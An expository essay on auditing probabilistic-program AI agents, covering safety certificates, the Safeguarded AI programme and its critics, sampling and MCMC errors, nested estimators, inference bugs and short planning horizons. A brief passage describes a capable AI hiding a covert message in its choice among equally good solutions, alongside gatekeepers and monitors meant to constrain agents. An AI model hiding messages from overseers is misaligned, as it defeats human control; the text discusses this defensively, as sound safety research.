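A certificate can avoid sampling altogether. Imagine a robot on a slippery loading dock, 20 steps from the edge. Each second it moves one step away from the edge with probability 0.6 and slides one step toward it with probability 0.4. Give each position the number (2/3)ˣ, where x is the distance to the edge in steps. The average of this number after the next move is

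0.6 × (2/3)ˣ⁺¹ + 0.4 × (2/3)ˣ⁻¹ = (2/3)ˣ

so on average it never rises. It is 1 at the edge and about 0.0003 at the start. A quantity that is never negative and never rises on average can climb from 0.0003 to 1 with probability at most 0.0003. The robot's chance of ever falling off is therefore no more than about 1 in 3,300, however long it stays on the dock.

Mathematicians call such a quantity a supermartingale. Checking this one takes a line of algebra, but someone who didn't know the formula might take a long time to find it. In *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann wants software to support certificates that include supermartingales. When nobody can write a certificate by hand, Ammann hopes to train a neural network to act as one and have a small, trusted program check it.

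### The dispute over feasibility

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, an AI safety researcher who attended the workshop where the paper took shape, doesn't believe its central claims. Hatfield-Dodds complains that advocates talk about closed, well-understood domains when asked whether the approach is feasible, but about AI in general when they argue that the world needs it. Hatfield-Dodds thinks nobody will produce sound overapproximations that are tight enough to be useful. In the robot example, this would mean every speed limit is either too low to be true or too high to let the robot cross.

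Another critic, Andrew Dickson, argues that proofs apply to symbols and not to the physical world. Engineers formally verified that the landing software of NASA's Perseverance rover was free of certain internal faults. But by one analysis Dickson cites, software accounts for about 20 percent of the failure risk of a Mars mission, so even perfect software would leave the other 80 percent. Dickson also thinks the most serious threats are too complex to model. For example, proving that a new virus is harmless would require simulating it inside a human body for years, while in 2022 a leading research team simulated one very simple cell for 20 minutes.

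Ammann replies that a safety proof doesn't need such a simulation. Showing that none of the virus's proteins can get it into a human cell would be enough to rule out infection. This test would also reject some useful gene therapies, just as the robot's speed limit makes it wait for slow walkers. This is a good answer to the claim that only a full simulation will do, but researchers would still have to establish a reliable bound on how proteins interact, and the test covers only one way of causing harm.

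Ammann also answers the broader point about the physical world by arguing that every safety method relies on assumptions that could be wrong, and this one puts them in writing, where other people can challenge them. A monitor can compare the model's predictions with what happens and hand control to the backup if they diverge. Hatfield-Dodds likes monitors but thinks planning for one makes no sense if you believe you have a guarantee. That objection seems hasty, since the guarantee covers only the world model and the monitor checks for that model's errors, though the word "guaranteed" is easy to misunderstand.

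The critics have a stronger case about human psychology. The approach is meant for AI that may be able to manipulate people, and one commenter asked how anyone could produce a sound overapproximation of a human mind. A pedestrian can move only so far in 1.5 seconds, but there is no comparable limit on what a reader might do after a persuasive message. A verifier that had to allow for every reaction would have to block almost every message.

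Ammann largely concedes this. Natural language is too open a domain, and Ammann doesn't consider the approach promising for chatbots or for problems that depend on what individual people do. Ammann recommends it for electrical grids, supply chains and similar systems that scientists understand well. For a very capable AI, Ammann suggests also requiring a proof that its answer is the only correct one. If a scheduling problem has 1,024 equally good solutions, the AI could hide a 10-bit message in its choice among them. If there is only one solution, the AI can only give it or decline, which conveys at most one bit.

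In the comments on an online post about Dalrymple and colleagues' paper, a critic argued that a world model has to distinguish ordinary code from code that exploits an unknown security flaw. Without that ability, a cautious model would block all code, but a model with it might need to be nearly as intelligent as the AI it checks. A defender answered that the model only has to predict the variables in the specification, just as engineers can prove that a bridge will withstand an earthquake of a given size without modeling the climate. The critic replied that safety variables can depend on almost anything.

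The two views are right about different specifications. Checking that a program never opens a network connection requires a model of one computer, but checking that it never harms anyone could require a model of everybody it affects. Dalrymple and colleagues argue that if an AI can reliably carry out complicated, dangerous plans, sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. That is plausible, but such a model might exist only inside the AI, in a form nobody can audit.

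Hatfield-Dodds wanted a demonstration, and offered a bet about a proposed lock that would come with a proof that nobody could pick it. Hatfield-Dodds predicted that nobody would try to make the lock, or that it would fail in design, in manufacture or when a lock picker tried to open it. The discussion soon turned to what counts as picking, and one participant wondered about a robot arm that takes the key from Hatfield-Dodds's pocket. Defenders said it was unfair to dismiss the whole approach as vaporware so soon, since several funded projects would test it.

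### Safeguarded AI in 2025 and 2026

Most of those projects belong to Safeguarded AI, a £59 million program of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) that began in mid-2024. Dalrymple was its first director. ARIA originally planned to have AI and people build a "gatekeeper" that would keep an autonomous agent within agreed limits, and to demonstrate it in at least one narrow domain. The University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (April 2025) reported that nine teams would work on the applications part of the program.

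ARIA then cancelled a planned machine-learning project. In the agency's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that general AI models had improved so fast that he expected them to acquire many of the necessary skills anyway. The £18 million went to tools for modeling and proof instead. ARIA later dropped a planned call for applications in physical systems and turned to cybersecurity. Ammann, who succeeded Dalrymple as director, wrote in May 2026 that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely.

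ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* lists eight new cybersecurity projects that share £22 million. It also describes a team working on pharmaceutical supply chains. The team interviewed more than 80 people in the industry and built a library of mathematical models of its processes, which could become the audited world models of level 3. But the page doesn't describe a gatekeeper that checks a deployed agent's actions, so it doesn't provide the demonstration Hatfield-Dodds asked for.

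Verification of probabilistic programs is further along for small models than for large ones. When a program has few possible runs, as in the example of Tom's dinner, it can be verified by enumerating them all. Dalrymple and colleagues cite a planning algorithm from 2005 that gives guaranteed bounds in worlds with chance. For larger systems, ARIA's *Funded projects* lists a Birmingham team working on supermartingale certificates and a York team building a framework to model and verify systems with random behavior. The theory teams jointly aim to define formally the languages for world models, specifications and certificates, which is an earlier stage than a finished verifier.

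There is much stronger evidence that AI has reduced the work needed to prove things about ordinary software. Ammann (2026) writes in *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone* that verifying seL4, the small core of an operating system, took about 27 person-years for 9,300 lines of code, or roughly one and a half lines per working day. Early in 2026, a team used general-purpose AI to rewrite the compression library zlib in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, and to prove that decompressing a compressed file always returns the original.

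The physicist Max Tegmark, another co-author of the 2024 paper, reports in *Provably Safe AI* (2025) that the success rate for automatically verifying programs rose from 68 to 96 percent in a year. When AI also had to write the program, it succeeded on 82 percent of tasks in the language Dafny, 44 percent in Rust and 27 percent in Lean. The program that checks the finished proofs needs only about 300 lines of Python. A person could read that in an afternoon and wouldn't have to trust the AI that wrote the proofs.

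Making proofs easier to produce does not make it equally easy to decide what to prove. The zlib theorem fits in one sentence and needs no model of the outside world, but a program that copied files without compressing them would also satisfy it. A certificate for the delivery robot also assumes that pedestrians stay below 3 meters per second, which someone has to establish by watching the footpath. Ammann expects people's attention to shift to specifications and assumptions as AI takes over the proofs. The program is therefore funding tools that show reviewers edge cases and counterexamples, because people can misread a formal specification even when they can see all of it.

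## How often sampling errors change the chosen action, and whether they can be detected

An agent that can't enumerate every case has to estimate its expected utilities from random runs, so each estimate is slightly off. The errors matter only if they change which action scores highest. If every estimate is within ε of the true value, and the best action's true value is more than 2ε above any other's, the agent still ranks the best action first. This is because errors can lower the best action's score by at most ε and raise any other action's score by at most ε.

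Tom's French restaurant leads by 2.1, so the ranking is safe if both estimates are within 1.05 of their true values. Single Italian meals have a standard deviation of about 6.6, but an average over 1,000 simulated meals has a standard deviation of 0.21 and misses that margin less than once in a million runs. With 100 meals per restaurant, at least one estimate misses the margin in about 12 percent of runs. The agent still ranks the restaurants correctly in more than 99 percent of runs, because most of these errors are too small, or in the wrong direction, to close the gap. The rule is therefore cautious, and an agent that breaks it may well still choose the right restaurant.

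An auditor can apply the rule without running anything. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability, bounds the error of an average using only the highest and lowest possible values, which are 8 and −10 here. About 880 simulated meals per restaurant are enough to keep both estimates within 1.05 of their true values with 99 percent confidence. If the lead were 0.21 instead of 2.1, the agent would need about 88,000 per restaurant. Mistakes also matter less when the lead is small, since if all the agent's estimates are within ε of the true values, the action it ranks first is at most 2ε worse than the best.

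The rule preserves the ranking of actions, but not how often a softmax agent takes each one. With α = 1, errors of 1.05 in opposite directions would be enough to make Tom's agent choose French half the time instead of 89 percent of the time.

All of this depends on having a true limit on the error, which can be hard to get.

### A rare disaster

Suppose action A always yields a utility of 1. Action B yields 2, except that one time in 1,000 it yields −10,000, so its expected utility is about −8. A leads by about 9, a much bigger lead than Tom's.

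An agent that simulates each action 100 times and picks the one with the higher average usually misses the disaster, as Tom's agent missed the allergy, so it chooses B in 90 percent of runs. With 1,000 simulations of each action it chooses B in 37 percent of runs, and with 10,000 in about one run in 22,000.

Having the agent estimate its own error from the spread of its samples makes things worse, because the estimated error is smallest in the runs where the agent is wrong. If no disaster turns up, all the samples of B are exactly 2, so the spread and the estimated error ε are both 0. The rule then seems to hold easily, with B ahead by 1.

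Hoeffding's inequality avoids this trap because it uses the range of possible results, but it requires about 13 million samples. That is far more than necessary, since about 4,600 would include at least one disaster 99 percent of the time. *ProbTest* (2025), which describes a method for testing programs with random behavior, notes that testers often run such a program an arbitrary number of times and hope to trigger any bugs. Its method instead uses tests with statistical guarantees, but any such guarantee requires testers to choose the smallest probability worth worrying about. If a disaster has a one-in-a-million chance, they need about 4.6 million runs instead of 4,600.

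Simulating the disaster more often than it really happens, and then correcting for the difference, takes much less computation. If the sampler makes half of B's results disasters, it multiplies each disaster by 0.002 and each ordinary result by 1.998. The expected average is still about −8, and with 100 samples B now ranks below A practically every time. This method, called importance sampling, works only if somebody knows where the disaster is.

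*Correctness of Sequential Monte Carlo Inference for Probabilistic Programming Languages* (2020) gives a correctness condition for a related family of samplers. The distribution a sampler draws from must give some probability to every outcome that is possible under the target distribution. Plain simulation of B meets this condition because it produces a disaster once in 1,000 draws. A sampler can therefore be formally correct and still lead the agent to the wrong action nine times out of ten.

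### A chain that gets stuck

Often a program can't draw independent samples, so it uses Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), which starts from one candidate and repeatedly proposes small changes. It accepts any change that raises the candidate's weight, and accepts a change that lowers the weight with a probability equal to the ratio of the new weight to the old. If the chain runs long enough, it visits each candidate in proportion to its probability.

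A hypothetical robot makes ten moves, each to the left or the right. The all-left plan has a reward of 5, the all-right plan has a reward of 6, and the other 1,022 plans have no reward. With α = 5, the all-right plan has a probability of 0.993. A reader could predict the robot's behavior in a few seconds.

Suppose a chain chooses the plan by changing one move at a time. Starting from a random plan, it moves among worthless plans for about 580 proposals on average before finding one of the two good ones, and it is equally likely to find either first. From the all-left plan, changing any one move lowers the payoff from 5 to 0, and the chain accepts such a change with probability e⁻²⁵. Reaching the all-right plan from there would take about 170 billion proposals on average, or almost two days at a million proposals per second.

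The error-margin rule doesn't help here. The chain hasn't visited the best plan, but it computes payoffs exactly, so ε is 0 for every plan it has visited.

Lowering α makes the chain move more easily. At α = 1 it leaves the all-left plan after about 150 proposals, but the all-right plan's probability falls to 0.26, so the robot usually does something worthless. A better fix is to add a proposal that reverses all ten moves at once. The chain then crosses from left to right in one step and rarely goes back. As with the disaster, the builder has to understand the problem well enough to think of adding this proposal.

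Solving a smaller version exactly doesn't always reveal what goes wrong at full size. With ten moves, enumeration is easy and shows the fault. With thirty moves, the all-right plan still has a probability of about 0.993, but a chain needs more than 500 million proposals to find either good plan. In a shorter run, the robot would move aimlessly instead of always going left.

### Estimates inside an exponential

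If Tom's program can't compute the average in `factor(alpha * that average)` exactly, it might draw an action, estimate the average from ten simulated outcomes, and weight the run by the exponential of alpha times the estimate. It would repeat this many times and add up the weights for each action.

Suppose an agent chooses between a safe action worth exactly 1 and a risky one whose results are normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 5. With exact expected values and α = 1, the agent takes the risky action 27 percent of the time. If it instead estimates the risky action's value by averaging ten draws, the estimate has a standard deviation of about 1.6. An estimate that is one standard deviation too high multiplies the action's weight by about 4.9, and one that is equally too low multiplies it by about 0.2. These errors don't cancel on average, since the mean multiplier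 over all possible estimates is e to the power 25 / (2 × 10), or about 3.5.

| Draws per estimate | Average multiplier | Chance of taking the risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 268,000 | more than 99.9% |
| 10 | 3.5 | 56% |
| 100 | 1.13 | 29% |
| 1,000 | 1.01 | 27% |
| Exact average | 1 | 27% |

The program approaches these percentages as the number of weighted runs increases, so more runs of the ten-draw version bring it closer to the wrong value, 56 percent. With one draw, the program is identical to the risk-seeking single-outcome program. A program written with the correct decision rule can therefore behave more like the incorrect one when it makes too few draws.

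If both actions had equally variable results, the multipliers would cancel. Otherwise, the agent favors the action with more variable results, and a large α makes this bias much worse. At α = 10, the multiplier is still 3.5 with 1,000 draws per estimate.

In *On Nesting Monte Carlo Estimators*, Rainforth, Cornish and colleagues (2017) studied this kind of calculation, in which one estimate sits inside another. They proved that the result is too high on average when the outer function curves upward, as the exponential does, and too low when it curves downward, as the logarithm does. In general, the estimate approaches the right answer only if the program increases both the outer runs and the inner draws. In their experiments, an estimator with a fixed number of inner draws converged at the usual rate, but to a wrong value.

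Their basic theorem requires that the outer function never be steeper than a fixed limit. The exponential has no such limit, but over Tom's utilities, which run from −10 to 8, its slope is at most e⁸, or about 2,981. They also proved a weaker form of convergence for functions with no limit on their steepness, as long as the average error from the inner estimates shrinks to zero.

The number of samples needed to reduce error grows quickly with each layer of nesting. An ordinary estimate needs 100 times as many samples to make its typical error ten times smaller. With one estimate nested inside another and a smooth outer function, it needs about 1,000 times as many, even if the program divides its samples well. Each further layer multiplies that figure by ten. A version of Evans and colleagues' planner that sampled each of ten future choices separately would have about ten layers of nesting,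 so it would need about a trillion times as many samples.

When the outer problem has only a limited number of cases, the program can estimate each case once, from all its samples, and apply the exponential afterward. Rainforth and colleagues proved that this restores the ordinary convergence rate. Tom's agent would compute one average for each restaurant instead of a new ten-meal average in every run. A cache does something similar for a planner with few states.

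### Agents that simulate other agents

Nested inference is harder to avoid when agents reason about each other. Rainforth (2018), in *Nesting Probabilistic Programs*, uses poker as an example. A player considering a bluff has to predict how an opponent will respond, and the opponent's response depends on what they infer about the player's cards from the bet, so the player's inference has to include the opponent's.

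Rainforth tested a small nested program in Anglican and compared its answer with a reference calculation that used five million outer runs with 1,000 inner draws each. Anglican's answer was far from the reference and close to what it would have been if the inner program had ignored its data. Anglican was in effect making two inner draws every time, a number fixed in the language's own code, so someone writing a poker program could neither see it in the program nor correct it by asking for more samples. *An Introduction to Probabilistic Programming* (2018), a textbook, describes similar faults in how other languages handle nested models.

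Some kinds of nesting are safe, though. If the outer program only weights its runs by how well an inner program fits some data, a fixed number of inner draws is enough, provided the weight is right on average. Nesting is also safe when the inner program is small enough to solve exactly. For other kinds of nesting, Rainforth proposed using more inner draws in later runs, such as 100 draws in the ten-thousandth run. The results matched the reference calculation, and the method's long-run bias is at most about twice that of a scheme that uses the full number of inner draws from the start.

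*Nested Reasoning About Autonomous Agents Using Probabilistic Programs* (Seaman, van de Meent and Wingate, 2018) avoids the bias in another way. In its program, a chaser looks for a runner on a map of Bremen. The chaser imagines routes the runner might take, and the imagined runner avoids routes that a simpler imagined chaser would watch. The program takes the exponential of the time each imagined runner is visible and then averages the results, which is correct even with few samples. Averaging the times before taking the exponential would have created the nested problem.

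But this computes a different quantity, which gives extra weight to lucky guesses about where the runner goes, as the single-outcome program does with a gamble. The chaser's sampler is therefore accurate for a decision rule that its designers might not have chosen if averages were easy to compute. An auditor who tested only the sampler would miss this difference in the decision rule.

### Faults in the inference software

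Inference software has ordinary bugs as well. In a 2018 paper, Dutta, Legunsen, Huang and Misailovic examined 118 reported bugs in three open-source systems, Edward, Pyro and Stan, and built ProbFuzz, a tool for testing these systems. In *Storm*, Dutta, Zhang and colleagues (2019) automatically shrank 47 programs that had made Stan or Pyro fail, to make the faults easier to find. For Stan, the reduced programs had 49 percent less code and needed 96 percent fewer iterations to show the failure.

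An auditor can't use a count of reported bugs to estimate how likely a given agent is to choose the wrong action, because the count covers only the faults people noticed and omits how often each one affects a result. There also seems to be no newer count, since *Software Testing Meets Bayesian Workflow* (Jarma, Dall and colleagues, 2026) still cites the 2018 and 2019 papers for bugs in inference systems.

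Their own study is about faults in models. They automated 17 checks from a popular statistics textbook and applied them to 59 models written in PyMC, a Python library. They warn that ordinary mistakes can leave a "quietly wrong posterior", where the program runs without crashing and gives a believable average. Even the short textbook example they use to introduce the subject turned out to have a small bug.

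Because samplers are random, a check might pass on one run and fail on the next. Jarma and colleagues ran each of 123 tests 200 times, and only six gave inconsistent verdicts. All six involved complex models, and one model accounted for two of them. This is encouraging for repeatable audits, but a verdict can be consistently wrong, just as the ten-draw program reliably settles on 56 percent.

They also inserted small faults automatically, such as replacing a multiplication with a subtraction. Most of the altered models crashed before any check could run, and the ones that passed their checks had almost the same output as the originals. It is therefore hard to tell from this experiment how many subtle modeling mistakes the checks would catch. Auditors would most like to know how often sampling errors change the action in a realistic set of agent programs, but nobody seems to have measured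 this.

### Testing the inference as well as the specification

People who favor readable agents can reply that an auditor can test the inference too, and statisticians have developed many tests for this purpose.

The easiest way to detect these errors is to rerun the agent with different random seeds. In the disaster example with 100 samples, five runs all choose B about 61 percent of the time, so agreement is weak evidence that the choice is right. With 1,000 samples, five runs disagree 89 percent of the time. Moderately increasing the number of samples makes the problem much easier to notice, though it doesn't reliably fix the agent.

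**Convergence diagnostics** compare several chains that start in different places. *Measuring the reliability of MCMC inference with bidirectional Monte Carlo* (Grosse, Ancha and Roy, 2016) describes the usual version, which checks that the chains differ from each other no more than each chain varies over time. A companion measure, the effective sample size, is the number of independent samples that would give an equally precise estimate. These checks require only a few extra chains, but both can mislead if every chain misses the same important region.

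For the ten-move robot, four chains that start from random plans end up on different sides in seven cases out of eight, and the diagnostic reveals the problem. In one case out of 16, all four end up on the left and the diagnostic shows nothing wrong. If all four start from the same default plan near the left end, they will end up on the same side far more often. Errors in the disaster example are harder to detect. Its draws are independent, so the effective sample size is as high as it can be, yet four batches of 100 samples contain no disaster 67 percent of the time. For the ten-draw estimates, the chains all give 56 percent, which is the correct value for the distribution they sample.

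Simulation-based calibration checks a sampler against cases with known answers. The tester draws a hidden value from the model, simulates data from it, and gives the sampler only the data. Over many rounds, the hidden value should be equally likely to fall anywhere in the ranking of the sampler's draws. If it usually ranks near the top or the bottom, the sampler is inaccurate. The check takes hundreds or thousands of complete inference runs. A simpler check in Jarma and colleagues' collection tests only whether the known values fall within the range that is most plausible under the model.

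An agent program has a goal instead of data, so the tester has to turn the goal into data. Suppose a lamp lights up with probability exp(5 × (payoff − 6)). Conditioning on a lit lamp then gives exactly the robot's distribution over plans. But if the tester draws plans at random, the lamp lights up only about once in 1,000 rounds, and the other rounds test the sampler on an easy problem unrelated to good plans. If the tester keeps only the rounds with a lit lamp, the hidden plan nearly always moves right at every step, and a sampler that gets stuck on the left fails the test quickly. With thirty moves, the tester would need about a billion random plans to find each round with a lit lamp.

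The standard version of this test can also miss a sampler that ignores the data and returns draws from the starting distribution, because the hidden values come from that same distribution. WebPPL's "forward" option is a sampler of this kind. The test also doesn't help with the rare disaster, where each simulated result is a valid draw but there are too few of them. The faulty program with the ten-draw estimates could pass if the tester used the same estimates to generate the cases.

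**Bidirectional Monte Carlo** estimates an upper bound on how far a sampler's distribution is from the correct one. It uses annealing, which starts from an easy distribution, such as random plans, and gradually changes it into the difficult one. This yields an estimate of the total weight of all the plans that tends to be too low on a logarithmic scale. Running the process backward from an exact sample yields an estimate that tends to be too high. On average, the gap between the two logarithmic estimates is at least as large as the Jeffreys divergence, a measure of the sampler's error that is zero for a perfect sampler. If the divergence is below 0.01, no action's probability is off by more than five percentage points.

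Grosse and colleagues added this method to WebPPL and Stan and tested it on small grids where they could compute the true divergence. One grid had four regions separated by a barrier, with 87 percent of the probability in one of them, much like the robot's two plans. With 1,000 annealing steps on that grid, the true divergence was about 1.09 and the bound was about 1.18. On an easy grid, the bound was more than ten times the true divergence, but still low enough to show that the sampler was working well.

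A sampler that returned each of the robot's good plans half the time would have a divergence of about 2.5, so testers could detect it from the gap. However, the method needs an exact sample to start the backward run. With simulated data, testers already have one, because they know the hidden values that produced the data. For real data, Grosse and colleagues simulate a similar dataset and check that the sampler behaves much the same on both, which they acknowledge is a heuristic. Getting an exact sample is harder for a planner, because it is usually a good plan, and finding a good plan is what the agent was built to do.

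The method also revealed a bug in WebPPL. In theory the backward estimate should rarely be lower than the forward one, but it was sometimes much lower. Grosse and colleagues traced this to an error in how the language sampled from a multivariate normal distribution, which nobody could have found by reading an agent program.

*AIDE* (Cusumano-Towner and Mansinghka, 2017) compares a fast sampler with a slower "gold standard" that the tester trusts. The algorithm estimates how likely each sampler was to produce a given output by reconstructing the random choices that could have led to it. In one test, a sampler missed one of a distribution's two peaks. A common check suggested that the sampler had nearly converged, but AIDE reported a large error.

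AIDE needs a good gold standard, such as a run with hundreds of thousands of samples, and extra computation for every output it examines. The gold standard may also have the same fault as the sampler being tested. A chain that starts at the robot's all-left plan and runs for a billion steps still has less than a 1 percent chance of reaching the all-right plan, so comparing it with a shorter chain wouldn't reveal the problem. Cusumano-Towner and Mansinghka also caution that AIDE isn't yet practical for general MCMC. AIDE would do better with the nested estimates if the gold standard used 1,000 draws instead of ten.

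Both methods check samples one at a time, so they would give the disaster example a perfect score, because every simulated result comes from exactly the right distribution. The auditor has to test the chosen action instead, by comparing the agent's choices with those of a copy that uses 10,000 samples. A handful of runs would be enough here. For a one-in-a-billion disaster, the copy would need billions of samples, so the auditor would do better to search the world model for large losses.

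### Better samplers and better records

Newer software removes some of the chances for error. *SMCP3* (2023), a summary from the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, describes a family of samplers by Alexander Lew, George Matheos, Zhi-Xuan, Russell, Mansinghka and others. Like Zhi-Xuan's goal-inference system, these samplers update a set of weighted guesses as data arrive. The user writes one program for the world model and others for revising the guesses, and the software can automate the rest. The aim is for an agent to keep well-calibrated estimates of its uncertainty, so it can act cautiously or ask a question when it doesn't know what someone wants.

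This makes the fixes for the robot and the disaster easier to use, because a programmer can write an update that reverses a whole plan or proposes the disaster more often. But the programmer still has to think of the update. The usual guarantee for samplers like these describes what happens with unlimited computation. Cusumano-Towner and Mansinghka point out that it is typically hard to say how accurate a sampler is after a finite run. The error-margin rule can't be applied without a figure for that accuracy.

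Other tools record how a model was built and tested. *Multi-Agent Systems for Traceable Bayesian Workflow* (Sun, Gordon and Ge, 2026) presents a system in which AI agents write probabilistic programs, run the inference, interpret the diagnostics and revise the models, leaving what the paper calls "complete audit trails". *AgentBayes* (Farhang, Erickson and colleagues, 2026) divides similar work between an agent that explores the data and criticizes the models and another that writes and fits them. The two agents exchange short structured reports. Both systems analyze data rather than choose actions, but a builder could record an agent program's development in the same way.

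A record like this can expose a problem that the final program and its test results would hide. Suppose an automated system runs four chains for the ten-move robot and, if they disagree, reruns them with new seeds until they agree. The chains are as likely to agree on the left as on the right, so the system will accept the wrong plan half the time, and the accepted run will always pass the diagnostic. An auditor who received only that run would have no reason to doubt it. A full log would also show the failed attempts before it, about seven on average. The record can't make a weak diagnostic stronger, however. If four chains all settle on the left, the log will show a pass.

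## What the agent ignores when its planning horizon is cut short

An agent can compute every expected utility exactly and still choose badly if it stops adding them up too soon. In the planner by Evans and colleagues, the functions that choose and score actions call each other until time runs out. A programmer who can't afford the whole calculation can start the countdown at a smaller number, H. The score of an action is then

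EU(s, a, H) = U(s, a) + E[ EU(s′, a′, H − 1) ]

and nothing is added once the countdown reaches 0. The agent carries out the first action of its plan, observes the result, and plans H steps ahead again from there. Engineers call this receding-horizon planning.

A shorter planning horizon leaves the agent far fewer sequences of moves to consider. With four possible moves, there are 1,024 sequences over five steps, compared with 1.1 trillion over 20. Planning less also lets the agent act sooner. *Agent Design Space*, a section of an AI textbook, gives the example of a delivery robot that has to avoid a person, and may do better to act quickly than to work out the best path.

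When the planning horizon is cut to H steps, the program never applies the utility function to anything after step H, so later penalties and rewards have no effect on the agent's choice, even though the text of the function is unchanged.

### A penalty and a payoff just out of range

Suppose an action is worth +1 now and −100 at step 5, while doing nothing is worth 0. A four-step planner scores the action at 1 and takes it, but a five-step planner scores it at −99 and does nothing.

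The same thing happens with delayed benefits. Suppose a project yields a reward of −1 at each of the first three steps and 10 at step 4. A three-step planner scores the project at −3 and never starts it, although its total reward over all four steps is 7.

| Score, where doing nothing is 0 | 3-step planner | 4-step planner | 5-step planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action with a delayed penalty | 1 | 1 | −99 |
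| Project with a delayed payoff | −3 | 7 | 7 |

Both the −100 and the 10 are visible in the code, so a reader who didn't know the horizon would expect the agent to refuse the action and start the project.

Replanning doesn't help in either case. The penalty comes into the four-step planner's range one step after it takes the action, when the agent can no longer avoid it. If the action is available at every step, the agent takes it again, because the old penalty will arrive whatever it does and the new one is still out of range. Over 20 steps it earns 20 points and incurs 16 penalties, for a total of −1,580.

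The three-step planner rejects the project at every step. But if someone else completes the first stage, the payoff falls within its planning horizon and the agent finishes the project. A tester who started the agent at that point would see nothing wrong.

*Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports similar traps in agents built on language models. The agents answered questions by following links through a network of facts, choosing each link either by its immediate score or by looking ahead. Those that relied on immediate scores often picked a first link that looked good but led nowhere useful. When the researchers forced a correct first step, all the strategies did equally well, but when they forced a bad one, all of them failed because planning well afterward didn't repair the damage.

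### How much can lie beyond the horizon

An auditor can put a limit on what a short horizon leaves out if the agent discounts the future, which means that it multiplies a reward t steps away by γᵗ, for some γ below 1. If no single reward is larger than R in size, everything after the first H steps is worth at most

γᴴR + γᴴ⁺¹R + γᴴ⁺²R + … = γᴴR / (1 − γ)

With γ = 0.99, R = 1 and H = 50, the rewards beyond the planning horizon are worth at most 0.605 / 0.01, or about 60. All the rewards together are worth at most 100, so a 50-step planner may be ignoring more than half of the total possible value.

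The error-margin rule for sampled estimates also works here, with this bound as the error. The agent's top-scoring action is certain to be the best one only if it leads by more than twice the bound, or about 121. But over 50 steps, the scores of two actions can't differ by more than about 79, so an auditor who knows only γ, R and H can't be certain that any action the agent chooses is the best one. The horizon must reach 69 steps before the rule can certify any choice, and 528 steps before it can certify a lead of 1.

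A small increase in γ can greatly increase the reward that a shortened horizon leaves out. At γ = 0.9, a 50-step horizon leaves out at most about 0.05 of a possible 10 in discounted reward. Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015), in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, note that tree-search planners usually set the horizon to 1/(1 − γ). At γ = 0.99, that is 100 steps, which leaves out up to 37 of a possible 100.

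R must be at least as large as the worst penalty in the utility function, however unlikely that penalty is. If one kind of accident has a utility of −1,000, the 50-step bound rises to about 60,500. If the agent doesn't discount future utility, the bound is R times the number of steps left out, which is infinite for an agent that runs forever.

These are worst cases, and the real loss is often much smaller. *On Structural Properties of MDPs That Bound Loss Due to Shallow Planning* looks at planners with accurate world models and identifies features of the rewards and transitions that limit the loss. For example, if the agent can undo any move in two steps, it loses only a few steps' worth of reward from one wrong move, though a short-sighted agent may keep making the same wrong move. To use results like these, an auditor has to study the world model as well as the horizon.

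### Estimating what comes after

Planners can recover much of the lost foresight by estimating the value of the last state in each plan. A plan's score is then its rewards over H steps plus γᴴ times that estimate. In the penalty example, even a one-step planner would reject the action if it estimated the resulting state's value at −100. With γ = 0.99 and a 50-step horizon, an estimate accurate to within 5 cuts the possible error from about 60 to about 3.

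*Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (Nguyen and Ramanujan, 2022) lists the usual sources of such estimates in game programs: random playouts to the end of the game, handwritten formulas and trained neural networks. A neural network, as in AlphaGo, makes part of the decision unreadable again. If its estimate for the state after the action is −0.5 instead of −100, a one-step planner takes the action, and an auditor won't find the reason in the world model or the utility function.

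The estimate can also be ordinary code. *Code World Models for General Game Playing* (Lehrach et al., 2025) describes a system in which a language model turns a game's rules into a program and writes value functions to make the search more efficient. Such code is easier to inspect, but it doesn't settle what the agent should do.

Suppose the code for the project example counts each finished stage as worth c points at the end of the plan. The three-step planner then scores the project at 3c − 3 and starts it if c is above 1. A reader can easily find c, but it isn't in the utility function. To judge whether c is right, the reader would have to work out what finished stages lead to, which is the calculation the short horizon was supposed to avoid.

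### When looking further makes the choice worse

Using the longest horizon the computer can handle is a good remedy when the planning problem is solved exactly and the world model is accurate. If the world model is inaccurate, a longer horizon can make the agent's choices worse.

Jiang and colleagues tested this on 1,000 random decision problems, each with ten states, two actions and a true γ of 0.99. They gave a planner between 5 and 50 short recordings of random behavior, had it estimate the world model from them, and let it plan with various values of γ. They scored the resulting policies in the true problem, at the true γ. The best planning γ averaged between 0.4 and 0.65 and rose with the amount of data. By the 1/(1 − γ) rule, this corresponds to looking two or three steps ahead instead of 100.

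Their explanation is overfitting. If the planner ignores the future completely, only one policy can be best (barring ties), whatever transitions it estimates from the data. With a long enough horizon, at least 256 of the 1,024 possible policies in a problem of this size could be best under some world model, so the planner has many more chances to pick one that fits noise in the data.

I would be wrong to read this as a general case for short horizons, one might say, and the design explains why.

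Random problems like these rarely contain a large penalty that arrives many steps after the choice that caused it, so a planner loses little by ignoring the distant future. In the penalty example, a planner with γ = 0.3 would discount the −100 to less than 1 in magnitude and take the action.

Jiang and colleagues found the same pattern when the world model was accurate but the search was limited. They used a version of RockSample, the rock-collecting task, on a 7 × 8 map, and let a tree-search planner simulate 5,000, 20,000 or 100,000 futures per decision. An intermediate search depth always earned the most reward, and the best depth grew with the number of simulations. An auditor who asked for a longer horizon without more computation could therefore get a worse agent.

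Wang, Fan and Huang (2026), in *Not All Errors Matter*, deliberately added errors to an agent's world model. The agent had to fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal, planning one, two or four steps ahead. Errors in variables that affected the task, such as the key's position, did more harm the deeper the agent planned, while errors in irrelevant variables did no harm at any depth. At a depth of four, the agent succeeded 97 percent of the time with one model and 37 percent with another, though the models' total errors differed by only 1 percent. But the planner had exact values for the states at the end of its plans, so it had little to gain from planning deeper, and the experiment mostly measures the harm of doing so with a flawed model.

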